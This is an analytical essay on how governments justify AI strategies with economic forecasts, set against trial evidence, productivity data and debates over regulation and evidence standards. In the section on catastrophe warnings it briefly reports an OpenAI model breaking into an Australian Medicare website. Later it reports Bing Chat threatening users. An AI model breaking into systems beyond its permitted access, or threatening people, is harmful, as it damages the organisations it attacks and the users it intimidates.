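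Lobbying records could help show who asked for what, but Australia's federal register covers only lobbying firms and their clients, not companies' own staff, and does not list meetings or what the lobbyists wanted. Public submissions to the Commission show that business groups generally favoured delaying mandatory rules. They do not show what anyone told a minister in private, or whether the minister had already decided.

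Internal papers are most likely to settle the question. Under freedom-of-information law, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released some emails about the drafting of the Plan, with large parts removed. On 27 November 2025, five days before publication, an adviser in Ayres's office sent round the latest version and wrote that final edits were still to come from the Prime Minister's office and the office of another minister, Amanda Rishworth. Political offices were therefore still changing the text at that stage, but the email doesn't show what they changed or whether anyone mentioned the A$116 billion. A briefing in which officials advised ministers to drop the guardrails because of the forecast would be strong evidence that the forecast had influence. A draft that dropped the guardrails soon after the Commission's advice arrived would also be strong evidence of influence,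 but of the advice rather than the forecast.

The table lists no experiments for either case, and a cabinet decision probably can't be tested that way, since nobody can rerun one. Researchers could test part of the effect by showing voters or officials the same proposed rule with different introductions. One group would read that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy, another that Australia was falling behind in a race, and a third would read only the rule. If support were lower in the first group than in the third, the number would have changed people's minds even though it contains no information about the rule. A fourth group could read an estimate of what the rule would cost, which is the information the argument needs. If that estimate changed opinions no more than the A$116 billion did, readers would be treating a forecast about AI as if it were a forecast about the rule.

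## What happened when the promises were tested

Researchers can now compare some of the promised benefits of AI with measured ones. The comparison is easiest in public services, where an office or hospital can give a new tool to some people and not to others. For firms, most of the evidence comes from surveys. For whole economies, it comes from national statistics, which combine the effects of AI with those of other changes.

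### Twenty-six minutes a day

In autumn 2024 the British government tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The largest of three evaluations, the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), covered 12 organisations. Two of the 12 also published their own studies, the Department for Business and Trade in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026).

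| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade | Department for Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Evidence on time saved | 7,115 survey answers | 300 one-week diaries | Surveys of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users |
| How officials calculated it | Midpoints of the time bands that users ticked | Users' estimates for each task, corrected for wasted and extra work | Statistical comparison of users with non-users |
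| Result | 26 minutes a day | From 1.3 hours saved on a written draft to 0.6 hours lost on scheduling | 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks |

The 26-minute figure comes from a single survey question. Users ticked a band between "none or less than 5 minutes" and "more than an hour" a day, and officials averaged the midpoints, counting the top band as 60 minutes. Nobody timed any work. Respondents also seem to have used Copilot more than non-respondents. Microsoft's usage data showed that about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous month, but only 2% of respondents said they did not use it at all. If that fifth saved no time, the average per licence falls to about 21 minutes (own arithmetic).

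The Government Digital Service said that the savings were self-reported and that it could not tell how people had used the time. A ministerial statement on the day of publication, reproduced by UK Parliament (2025), praised the experiment's "robust methodology" and "eye-opening findings". Microsoft converted the 26 minutes into nearly two weeks a year for each person and predicted a significant productivity boost across the public workforce. That prediction assumes that officials turn most of the saved minutes into useful work, which the experiment could not observe.

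The business department used a more careful method. For a week, its staff recorded each task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without it. Evaluators counted the time as lost if staff threw the result away or did the task only because they had Copilot. These corrections turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating an image into a loss of half an hour, and cut the saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6. Across all tasks, the saving was roughly 24 minutes a day for each person who recorded their tasks, against more than 50 minutes before the corrections (own arithmetic). So the cross-government figure may be about right for people who use the tool, although both figures depend on users' guesses about how long a task would otherwise have taken.

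To check those guesses, the department watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. The Copilot users summarised a report better and in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for the others. They also made slides faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. In Excel they were slower and less accurate. With so few people, differences in skill could explain much of this, and newer models may do better at slides and spreadsheets than the 2024 models did.

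The business department's evaluation of Copilot is best known for the statement in its summary that it found no evidence that time savings had improved productivity. Later in the document, the evaluators explain that productivity was not a key aim and that they collected little data on it. Their main attempt to see an effect from outside was to ask six colleagues without Copilot whether they had noticed one, and none had. The evaluation therefore leaves open whether Copilot improved productivity.

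The welfare department's study had the strongest design of the three because it included a comparison group, and it adjusted for age, job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. But staff had received licences on a first-come, first-served basis, and nobody measured how they worked beforehand. The study's figure of 19 minutes saved is also hard to compare with the others. The department reports savings of 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 on email, so the 19 must be some kind of average over the eight tasks, not their total.

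There is a good case for the trials despite these flaws. Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a working day. Australia's Productivity Commission calculated that a productivity rise of under 0.3% would pay for a chatbot subscription, so a real saving of 6% could cover a much more expensive licence even if staff put only a fraction of the time to good use. Some benefits are not measured in minutes saved. Neurodivergent staff in the business department were more satisfied than others, and one official with hearing loss could stop worrying about missing key details in meetings.

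### What auditors and MPs found about the pilots

The Copilot trials were a small part of the government's testing of AI. For *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises public spending, drew on a survey of 87 public bodies by the National Audit Office, the state's independent auditor. About 37% of the bodies had deployed AI and 70% were piloting or planning it. The committee found no systematic way of collecting lessons from the pilots, and little evidence of success at scale. It warned that departments would pay to repeat each other's experiments.

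An official had told the committee that "you want to run pilots, work out what works and then scale them". Working out what works requires a measurement from before the pilot or a comparison group without the tool, and the Copilot trials mostly had neither. The business department could have run a proper experiment, because it gave about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff. Comparing them with colleagues who were not selected in the draw would have separated Copilot's effect from volunteers' enthusiasm. But evaluators collected diaries only from licence holders, and 82% of those diaries came from volunteers.

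In March 2026 the committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, wrote to the head of the Cabinet Office about the "26 minutes" figure. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026), he called the figure "curiously specific" and asked how officials had calculated it. He correctly guessed that it was a self-reported average, a fact that had been public for nine months. He also asked whether the time saved would outweigh the cost of licences, training, maintenance and extra security, a harder question that none of the three evaluations answers. The business department was still working on a value-for-money assessment when it published its findings.

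The government accepted that it needed to learn more from its pilots. It published guidance on evaluating AI tools and began testing an online "AI Knowledge Hub" for sharing results. But according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), the science department told the committee in May that most of its remaining deadlines for promised improvements had moved from early 2026 to the autumn or later. The delayed work includes a method for measuring what outdated systems cost and what it costs to leave them alone. Without it, officials will struggle to say how much an AI tool saves when it replaces an outdated system.

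The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reached a similar view of the wider digital programme in June 2026. It found that the government's roadmap lacked overarching measures of whether it was working. The committee wanted the Government Digital Service to publish a framework for evaluating digital spending, and departments to report against it every year. In July, the science department's most senior official told the Public Accounts Committee that the government would publish performance data once it was mature and consistent enough (Mian, 2026).

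### Breast screening in Sweden

Swedish researchers carried out a much stronger test, randomly assigning about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI, as is usual in Sweden. In the AI group, software rated each image for risk and marked suspicious areas, and a second radiologist read only the highest-risk images.

Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (January 2026). Screening with AI caught 80.5% of all the cancers that came to light either at screening or before the next appointment, against 73.8% without AI, and caused no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, the cancer news site ecancer reported that month.

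The number of cancers that appear between screening appointments is the best evidence of whether screening finds dangerous tumours in time. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. This matters for interpreting the 80.5% sensitivity, because a more sensitive test can also find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial shows that hospitals can use much less of their radiologists' time without missing more cancers, which is valuable where radiologists are scarce, but it does not establish that AI-supported screening saves lives.

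How much other health services would gain depends on how they read mammograms now. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop. Each hospital would also decide whether to use the 44% reduction in readings to save money or to shorten waits for other scans.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Trials of AI tutors, chatbots that coach a student through a problem, have given conflicting results. Three randomised trials reported in 2026:

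- In Sierra Leone, teachers led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress, and stronger students gained most, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (June 2026).
- In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low tested Khan Academy, an online practice site, with an AI tutor. In *One Click Away* (August 2026) they report small gains, much like those from the site without a tutor. Students seldom used the tutor.
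- At a US university, Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same courses, taught by 30 instructors. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, they found in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (October 2026).

A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and a loss of 0.37 moves the same student to about the 36th (own arithmetic). Both are large effects for education.

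The trials tested different things, so averaging their results would mean little. In Sierra Leone the teacher made sure students used the tutor, whereas in Tennessee students were mostly free to ignore it. At the university, students may have relied on the tutor for coursework and practised less, but that is a guess. One trial measured test scores and another measured final grades. Google DeepMind was also reporting on its own company's product. Random assignment prevents many errors, but it does not stop a company from publicising its good results more than its bad ones.

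A minister who buys tutors because of the Sierra Leone result would therefore also need to buy the lessons and teacher training. Even then, students typically learn more in a year in some countries than in others, so the same gain in test scores might amount to a few months of progress in a richer school system.

### More firms use AI, but no more report a profit from it

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and more than 60% do in computing and publishing. IMF staff put the US share at 36% in mid-2025 using a different survey, so estimates of use depend heavily on the question asked.

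Reported benefits have not kept pace. The consulting firm McKinsey asks companies whether AI has had any effect on their operating profit, and in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) the share saying yes was flat at 37%. Even a small effect counts, and the answers rely on managers' own estimates of how much profit to credit to AI. McKinsey sells advice on using AI, so it has little reason to understate the benefits.

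The 37% figure may also leave out some benefits, even if all the managers answered accurately, because it measures only effects on profit. If every insurer uses AI to handle claims more cheaply, competition may force them all to lower their premiums. Customers would then gain while profits stayed the same, and the McKinsey survey would record no effect.

Another possible explanation is that few employees use AI every day. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they used it at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. A company where one person in six uses AI every day is unlikely to see a large change in its accounts, however good the tools are. Daily use is low partly because of the tools themselves, since employees who found them indispensable would presumably use them more, but also because of employers'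 rules, weak training and habit.

### Output per hour and young workers' jobs

American businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour of work in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026). That was at the low end of the range for the past two years, so productivity growth has not picked up as more firms have adopted AI.

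These figures are evidence against large productivity gains from AI now, but they are almost no help in detecting small ones. Goldman Sachs's forecast of a 15% gain over ten years works out at about 1.4 percentage points a year. If AI were already adding that much, productivity from all other sources would be growing at only 0.7% a year, half its pace before the computer boom (own arithmetic). This is possible but unlikely, so either the largest gains are still to come or the forecast is too high. Acemoglu's forecast of about 0.05 points a year is far too small to detect in a statistic that moves by more than that from one quarter to the next.

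GDP grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter. According to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026), the revision to that figure reflected consumer spending and business investment driven by the AI build-out. Spending on data centres counts as output once builders and suppliers have done the work, long before the computers inside make anyone more productive. A government that cited this growth as proof that AI pays off would be confusing the cost of the investment with its return. The claim that AI brings growth is also clearly performative, because firms build in expectation of future benefits and that building raises GDP now.

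Governments have promised jobs as well as growth, and the evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, August 2026). In France, the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, October 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and noted that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

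The Canadian finding suggests a cause other than AI, since a general slowdown in hiring hits people looking for their first job hardest, though AI could also be contributing. If AI does explain the American gap, the gap is also evidence that AI saves labour, as productivity forecasts assume. That would support the promise of growth but undermine the promise of jobs. Workers' share of the gains is also in question. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, putting 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, as International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026). Many things besides AI affect that share.

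### The argument that the payoff comes late

Defenders of AI strategies have a serious explanation for these modest results. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in nearly every industry, and that, like electricity, it will pay off only after firms have reorganised around it. On this view, a flat 37% and ordinary productivity growth are normal in the early years of such a technology.

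Official figures could understate progress at first, according to the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. They call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it climbs. Suppose a firm takes five of its 100 staff off their normal work to retrain colleagues and redesign its procedures around AI. It sells a little less while paying for the same hours, so its measured productivity falls. The new procedures are an asset, like a machine, but statisticians do not record most of them as investment. When this unrecorded asset later helps the firm produce more, measured productivity rises by more than it should.

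Some of the trials fit this account. The Swedish hospitals changed who reads which mammogram, and the benefit came at once. In Sierra Leone, teachers built the tutor into their lessons. The British civil servants got a new tool for three months on top of their full-time jobs. Christmas interrupted the last month, and some said their workload kept them from taking full part in the training. The Public Accounts Committee also thinks that large benefits will require significant changes in how public bodies work. But these few cases differ in many other ways, so they illustrate the argument without testing it.

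The weakness of the argument is that it can excuse any disappointing result, so it needs to be clear what would count against it:

- Firms that redesigned their work around AI early should pull ahead of similar firms that bought the same tools and changed little. If they have not done so after several years, reorganisation is not what was missing.
- The share of firms reporting an effect on profit should rise with the number of years they have used AI. McKinsey's figure could hide such a rise if new and inexperienced users keep joining the sample, but if firms in their fifth year report no more benefit than those in their first, delay cannot explain it.
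- Firms should be spending heavily on retraining and redesign now. If few of them are, no hidden asset is accumulating, and the payoff is not simply late.

Anyone defending the largest forecasts also needs to say when the gains should appear. A thirty-year delay, as with electricity, looks too generous, because most firms already have the computers and networks that AI runs on, and AI has become cheaper much faster than electric motors did. If adoption continues to spread and American productivity growth is still no higher in the early 2030s, the case for those forecasts will be weak. Progress in AI itself will not settle the matter, because models have become much more capable since 2024, including in mathematics, while productivity growth has stayed within its recent range.

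### How a promise escapes testing

Many promises are worded or measured so that no result could contradict them. The documents of the past few years contain four common ways of doing this:

- The date is distant. Hardly any of the ministers behind Ireland's 2021 strategy are likely to be in office in 2035, when its promised doubling of growth falls due.
- The amount is "up to" something. Canada's promise of "up to 250,000" jobs by 2031 is an example.
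- The saving is potential instead of planned. No department had to deliver the £45 billion a year that British officials attached to "full potential digitisation".
- Officials measure adoption in place of benefit. Canada's target is for 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034. In the Copilot trial, a person who used the tool once in 30 days counted towards an adoption rate of about 80%.

Each of these has a legitimate use. A careful forecaster may want to state an upper limit, some benefits will take a decade, and adoption is sensible to track in the first year, when there is little else to measure. Mian's letter to the Public Accounts Committee mainly reports how many people complete training and the share of civil servants in digital jobs, which should rise from about 5% to 10% by 2030. Those are reasonable measures for a recommendation about skills. But a government that uses only such measures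 can meet every target without finding out whether services improved.

The source of a promise can be checked before its target date. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked for the evidence behind the claim in Clifford's Plan that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the UK economy by 2030. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the figure came from a 2023 report that Google had commissioned from the consultancy Public First. As with Canada's $187 billion, the number began with a company that sells AI, and readers could not tell this from the sentence in the Plan.

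Narayan also gave a newer estimate, that AI adoption and investment in data could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth. Filippucci and colleagues give the same range for countries like the UK. That would be worth £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, with a central estimate of £120 billion for adoption, though Narayan called the estimates "hugely uncertain". The central estimate is less than a third of the Plan's £400 billion. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, because the government's is for output, while Public First estimated "value", which can include benefits that national accounts leave out. Nobody can yet say that the £400 billion figure was wrong, because it is for 2030, but the government has stopped relying on it less than two years after publishing it.

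If the £400 billion figure had mattered much to the case for the Plan, cutting it by two thirds should have led ministers to review some of the 50 recommendations, or at least those whose costs grow with the promised benefit, such as expanding public computing twentyfold. Narayan's answer mentions no such review.

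## When it is reasonable to act on a promise

British ministers kept the Plan after replacing the £400 billion estimate that had supported it, but that alone does not make the Plan a mistake. A government can be right to act on an unproven benefit. It can also waste money on a promised benefit that would have arrived anyway. A fair judgement has to consider what ministers could have known, what they would have lost by waiting, and whether they could change course later.

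### The case for acting before proof

Much of the evidence about a technology comes only from using it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, call this learning by doing and distinguish it from learning by waiting, which happens as time passes. A hospital that installs an AI warning system soon finds out whether its nurses act on the alerts, which it cannot learn by reading about other hospitals. Waiting is useful too, since some side effects take years to appear and people can learn from others' mistakes without repeating them. But if every country waits, none can learn from the others' experience. And if AI brings large benefits only after firms have reorganised, as defenders of the largest forecasts argue, proof of those benefits will come long after governments needed it to make decisions.

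A promise can also help people start at the same time when they depend on each other. A software company won't write a tool for a shared format of hospital records until enough hospitals use the format, and hospitals have little reason to convert their records before the tool exists. If the government commits to the format, both have a reason to begin. This argument works for things a government controls, such as a data standard or a grid connection, but it is much weaker for a GDP forecast, which no government can promise to deliver.

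Early action can be cheap compared with the possible gain. Canada's strategy promises a gain in GDP about a hundred times its public spending, so the spending would pay for itself if it caused just 1% of that gain. But this reasoning can justify almost anything, because a large enough promise makes any cost look small. The government would still need a reason to think its spending causes even that 1%.

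A government that puts off investing in computing, training and repairs to its data is also making a bet, either that AI will matter little or that catching up will be easy. And if CHARTWatch caused the fall in unexpected deaths at St. Michael's, a similar hospital that waits five years for better evidence will lose patients it could have saved.

### The case for holding back

Those who supply forecasts often gain when others believe them, as Microsoft did with the figure in Canada's strategy. Companies have much more reason to publish a study that finds a large benefit than one that finds none, so governments hear a biased sample of forecasts.

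The people who pay may also be different from the people who gain. In the IMF model behind Britain's £47 billion estimate, high earners gained far more than low earners. Editors at the AI Now Institute argue that a handful of companies collect the benefits of AI industrial policy, while disadvantaged groups gain little and bear most of the harms. That is too strong as a generalisation, since patients also benefit when AI helps to find their cancer, but it is a good reason to check who pays for each programme and who gains from it.

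Money spent on AI is also unavailable for other uses. The AI Now editors ask whether governments should invest in educational technology at the cost of school lunches for more students, or in medical software over home healthcare. The comparison is fair when both would come from the same budget. It applies less well to the €150 billion that companies pledged to the EU's InvestAI, because that money would not otherwise have gone to school lunches. The alternatives need evidence too, since a minister who compares a cautious estimate for an AI tutor with a hopeful one for school lunches will be biased against the tutor.

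Finally, some commitments, such as buildings, power lines and long contracts, are hard to undo and outlast the forecast that justified them, so it matters a great deal how much a government could recover if the forecast proved wrong.

### Funding in full or in stages

Suppose a government is considering an AI system to help process benefit claims. The whole programme costs £100 million. If the system works, it will be worth £200 million to the public over its life. If it fails, it will be worth nothing, but the government will recover a quarter of its spending, for example by using the equipment elsewhere. Officials think the chance of success is 50%.

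If the government funds everything now, it gains £100 million on success and loses £75 million on failure, for an average gain of £12.5 million.

Alternatively, it could spend £20 million on a year-long first stage that shows whether the system works. If the system fails, the government stops and recovers £5 million, so it loses £15 million. If the system works, the government spends the other £80 million, but the delay cuts the benefit to £180 million, so it gains £80 million instead of £100 million. The average gain is now £32.5 million. Stages are better in this case because they greatly reduce the loss if the system fails and only slightly reduce the benefit if it works.

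The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were. All the figures are invented for the example.

| Assumption changed | Average result, funding in full | Average result, funding in stages | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +£12.5 million | +£32.5 million | Stages |
| Chance of success is 80% | +£65 million | +£61 million | In full |
| Chance of success is 10% | −£57.5 million | −£5.5 million | Neither |
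| A year's delay costs £70 million | +£12.5 million | +£7.5 million | In full |
| 80% of the money is recoverable | +£40 million | +£38 million | In full |
| The benefit is £400 million | +£112.5 million | +£132.5 million | Stages |

With the original figures, the government should do nothing if the chance of success is below about 16%, fund in stages between 16% and 75%, and fund in full above 75%. Officials therefore only need to know which of these ranges the probability falls in, and people who disagree widely about it can still reach the same decision.

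In the last row of the table, doubling the benefit raises the value of both options by £100 million and leaves the gap between them unchanged. This matters for national strategies because a larger forecast benefit is a reason to start a project, but it is a reason to fund the whole project at once only if it also makes delay more expensive. Ministers who argue for speed need to show what a year's delay would cost, which they cannot learn from the headline figures for AI's total value.

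The example also assumes that the first stage gives the right answer and that the government acts on it. If the government learns nothing from the trial and carries on anyway, the average gain falls to £2.5 million, less than from funding everything at the start. The British Copilot trials mostly lacked a comparison group, so the government risked learning nothing from them. A minister who announces the national rollout before the trial ends also loses most of the trial's value.

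Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. Deploying now brings immediate benefits, but the installed system may capture only part of later improvements. Rapid progress in AI can therefore be a good reason to delay full deployment. A pilot is better than waiting when the skills and knowledge the firm gains from it are worth more than it costs. Deploying now becomes more attractive if the system is modular, so that the firm can replace the AI model without rebuilding everything around it.

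The result is somewhat surprising coming from Tewari, a venture capital investor whose business depends on companies buying technology. It is based on a mathematical model that uses no data on real pilots and leaves out competition between firms. A government that wants to sell AI abroad, or fears a rival's army, could object that its main reason for hurrying is missing from the model. That objection is weaker for a tax office, which has no competitors.

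### Warnings of danger are promises too

A government that restricts AI to prevent a possible catastrophe is also acting on a claim about the future. The same questions apply, including who is making the claim and what would happen if the government wrongly accepted or rejected it.

Some critics treat catastrophe warnings as hype. Belsunces Gonçalves calls them "wishful worries", a term for imagined threats that draw attention away from urgent present problems. On this view, warning that AI could end humanity advertises the product's power and presents the executives who build it as the people best placed to keep it safe. One of his examples is Sam Altman, who warned the US Senate about the dangers of advanced AI in May 2023. Altman was also behind Worldcoin, a company offering identity checks for a world full of AI, so he stood to profit both from AI and from a product meant to address its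 dangers.

This is a good reason to examine a warning from an AI company closely, but it doesn't explain all the warnings. Yoshua Bengio, who does not sell AI, also gives them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by independent experts with guidance from over 100 specialists, finds documented harms from some of the risks it covers, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. Belsunces Gonçalves also relied on the view that human-level AI was almost entirely speculative, a view that looks much weaker after AI's results in mathematics and physics in 2026.

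Some of the warnings have since come true. People had long warned that AI systems might break into other organisations' computers, and in June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into an Australian Medicare statistics website. Anyone who had dismissed that warning as marketing was wrong. But an incident or advance mainly supports the claims closest to it. The breach is much weaker evidence for warnings of human extinction, just as an AI proof of a famous theorem is weak evidence that AI will raise GDP.

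Governments have reason to go slowly when pursuing a promised benefit, such as by building a data centre, because the spending cannot be undone, but they have reason to act early against a danger, such as the release of a dangerous model, because the harm may be irreversible. Koh and Sanguanmoo model the second case. A company decides how far to scale up a technology that society cannot scale back, and the company does not bear all the harm or may take an outsized share of the gain. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how fast the technology can grow that changes as evidence comes in. The guarantee holds whatever the company privately knows, which is useful because AI companies see their models before regulators do. The proof does not establish where the cap should be, and a real regulator would have to measure how far a technology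 has scaled, which is difficult for AI.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) conclude in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that adoption should be gradual if society can learn about a technology's risks over time. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress makes slower adoption the better choice, because more is at stake if something goes wrong. Officials who call AI's rapid progress a reason to hurry are assuming that the damage would be small.

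Precaution also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. Whether a rule is worth its cost depends on how likely the disaster is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an Australian rule costs A$1.2 billion a year, about 1% of the Productivity Commission's A$116 billion, and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost A$60 billion. The rule breaks even if the disaster would otherwise have a 4% chance of happening each year. At 1% the rule costs four times what it saves, and at 10% it saves two and a half times what it costs.

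Nobody knows these odds well. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI cannot be meaningfully estimated, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. The argument has force, but it applies equally to estimates of the chance that AI will add 16% to British output.

### How much evidence should a rule require?

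In 2024 Governor Newsom of California vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks and said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress had urged the veto, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of such harms. Around the same time, seventeen researchers, with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University as first author, argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

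Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard makes the evidence harder to get. They begin with the reasons why the existing evidence is lopsided:

- Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem and never published a report on what had gone wrong.
- Some harms are hard to measure. Researchers can easily test whether a chatbot uses slurs, but find it harder to detect subtle bias in how it describes people.
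- Unprecedented harms leave no record in advance. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth.

The tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. This history is a reason to ask who is calling for more evidence about AI and why, but it doesn't show whether they are right. Tobacco companies were wrong because the evidence against smoking was already strong, and the evidence for the worst AI risks is weaker.

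Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, since registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full, while the UK and Canada had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

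Casper and colleagues consider the cost of process rules close to negligible. That is plausible for a handful of large developers, many of which have already promised similar steps, but less so for organisations such as clinics and recruitment agencies, which Australia's dropped guardrails would have covered. The Productivity Commission objected that rules on testing and record-keeping do not directly prevent harm. Casper and colleagues would answer that these rules are meant to show where the harm is. Both can be right about different rules. A regulator learns something new from an incident report by a company training the most advanced models, but not from a form that repeats what a medical regulator already collects.

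The dispute also concerned conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to AI or technology companies that their article did not disclose. The article later carried a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The ties don't refute the argument, but readers should have known about them, just as Canadians should have known where the $187 billion came from.

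By June 2025 the two sides were closer than their language suggested. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) advised Newsom that evidence includes predictions and historical experience as well as harms that have already happened, and that early choices matter because they shape later ones. Casper and colleagues wanted something similar. SB 53, which Newsom signed a few months later, consists mainly of process rules.

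Governments could treat promised benefits in the same way. A small trial with a comparison group, like a process rule, costs little and produces evidence, so it should need little evidence to justify it. A gigafactory or a ten-year contract commits a government much as a ban does, so it should need much more evidence. Ministers apply a double standard if they demand observed harms before they regulate but accept a consultant's forecast before they spend. Campaigners do the same if they want rules because of a predicted catastrophe but dismiss every predicted benefit as hype.

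### Assumptions that nobody may challenge

A standard of evidence helps only if officials are willing to accept what the evidence shows. A Chatham House paper identifies four assumptions that governments repeat in AI policy without examining them: that AI is intelligent, that better AI requires more data, that countries are in a race, and that AI itself can be made ethical. The paper's warning that assumptions can become dogma also applies to useful ones, such as the common assumption that any AI system may be biased. That assumption leads officials to check for bias, but it would become a problem if they ignored evidence that a particular system was fair.

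The paper argues that acting critically may often do far less harm than acting on an optimistic assumption that turns out to be wrong. How often this is true needs testing too, because the harm done by caution depends on what people go without in the meantime. One of the paper's own counterpoints shows why. In 2023 it answered the claim that AI can do any task that needs human intelligence by arguing that these systems could only imitate narrow facets of intelligence. That was a reasonable view then, but a government that still held it at the end of 2026 would be making the mistake the paper describes.

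### Practical tests and where governments have used them

The simplest test is whether a government says who produced a figure and who paid for it. A British minister disclosed this for the £400 billion estimate, but only after an MP asked. The same information matters when outsiders advise on rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US federal agencies, classifies the evidence that commenters cite and their relationship to it. It separates issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow a government's options to the one they favour, from honest brokers, who use it to widen them. Both are legitimate, but officials need to know which kind of commenter sent a forecast.

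Officials can also correct for their own optimism. The UK government's *The Green Book (2026)* requires departments appraising significant public spending to raise their estimates of costs and time and lower their estimates of benefits, because past appraisals have tended to be too optimistic. Officials must also compare every shortlisted option with carrying on as usual, and should say how different groups would be affected. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* tells them to base the corrections for optimism on data from past or similar projects. A version hosted by the NHS in Wales, HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, lists percentages to use when officials have no better data, taken from a 2002 study by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald of how late and over budget past projects had run.

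This comparison with past projects works well for roads and buildings but is less useful for AI, because the percentages cover delays and capital costs, whereas promises about AI mostly concern benefits. A finance ministry could build a similar list from finished digital projects, recording each one's promised and actual savings. Britain would struggle to do this at present because it cannot even publish annual totals for its digital spending.

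The Treasury also asks officials to calculate switching values, meaning how far a key assumption could change before a project stopped being worth its cost. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an imaginary project called Willow, with benefits worth £3.54 million and costs of £2.96 million over five years. Its initial investment could rise by 29%, from £2 million to about £2.58 million, before costs exceeded benefits. A fall in benefits of about 16% would have the same effect (own arithmetic). The Copilot trial's estimate of 26 minutes saved a day fell by a larger percentage, to about 21 minutes, when people who had stopped using the tool were counted as saving nothing. A project with Willow's margin could therefore pass its appraisal on the higher estimate and fail on the lower one.

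These rules apply to proposals to spend money, and the UK government says officials should use them for regulations as well, but they do not cover headline figures in reviews or press releases. The £45 billion could therefore circulate for more than a year without anyone having to reduce it to correct for optimism. Departments could close this gap by applying the same corrections to any figure a minister uses to justify a decision.

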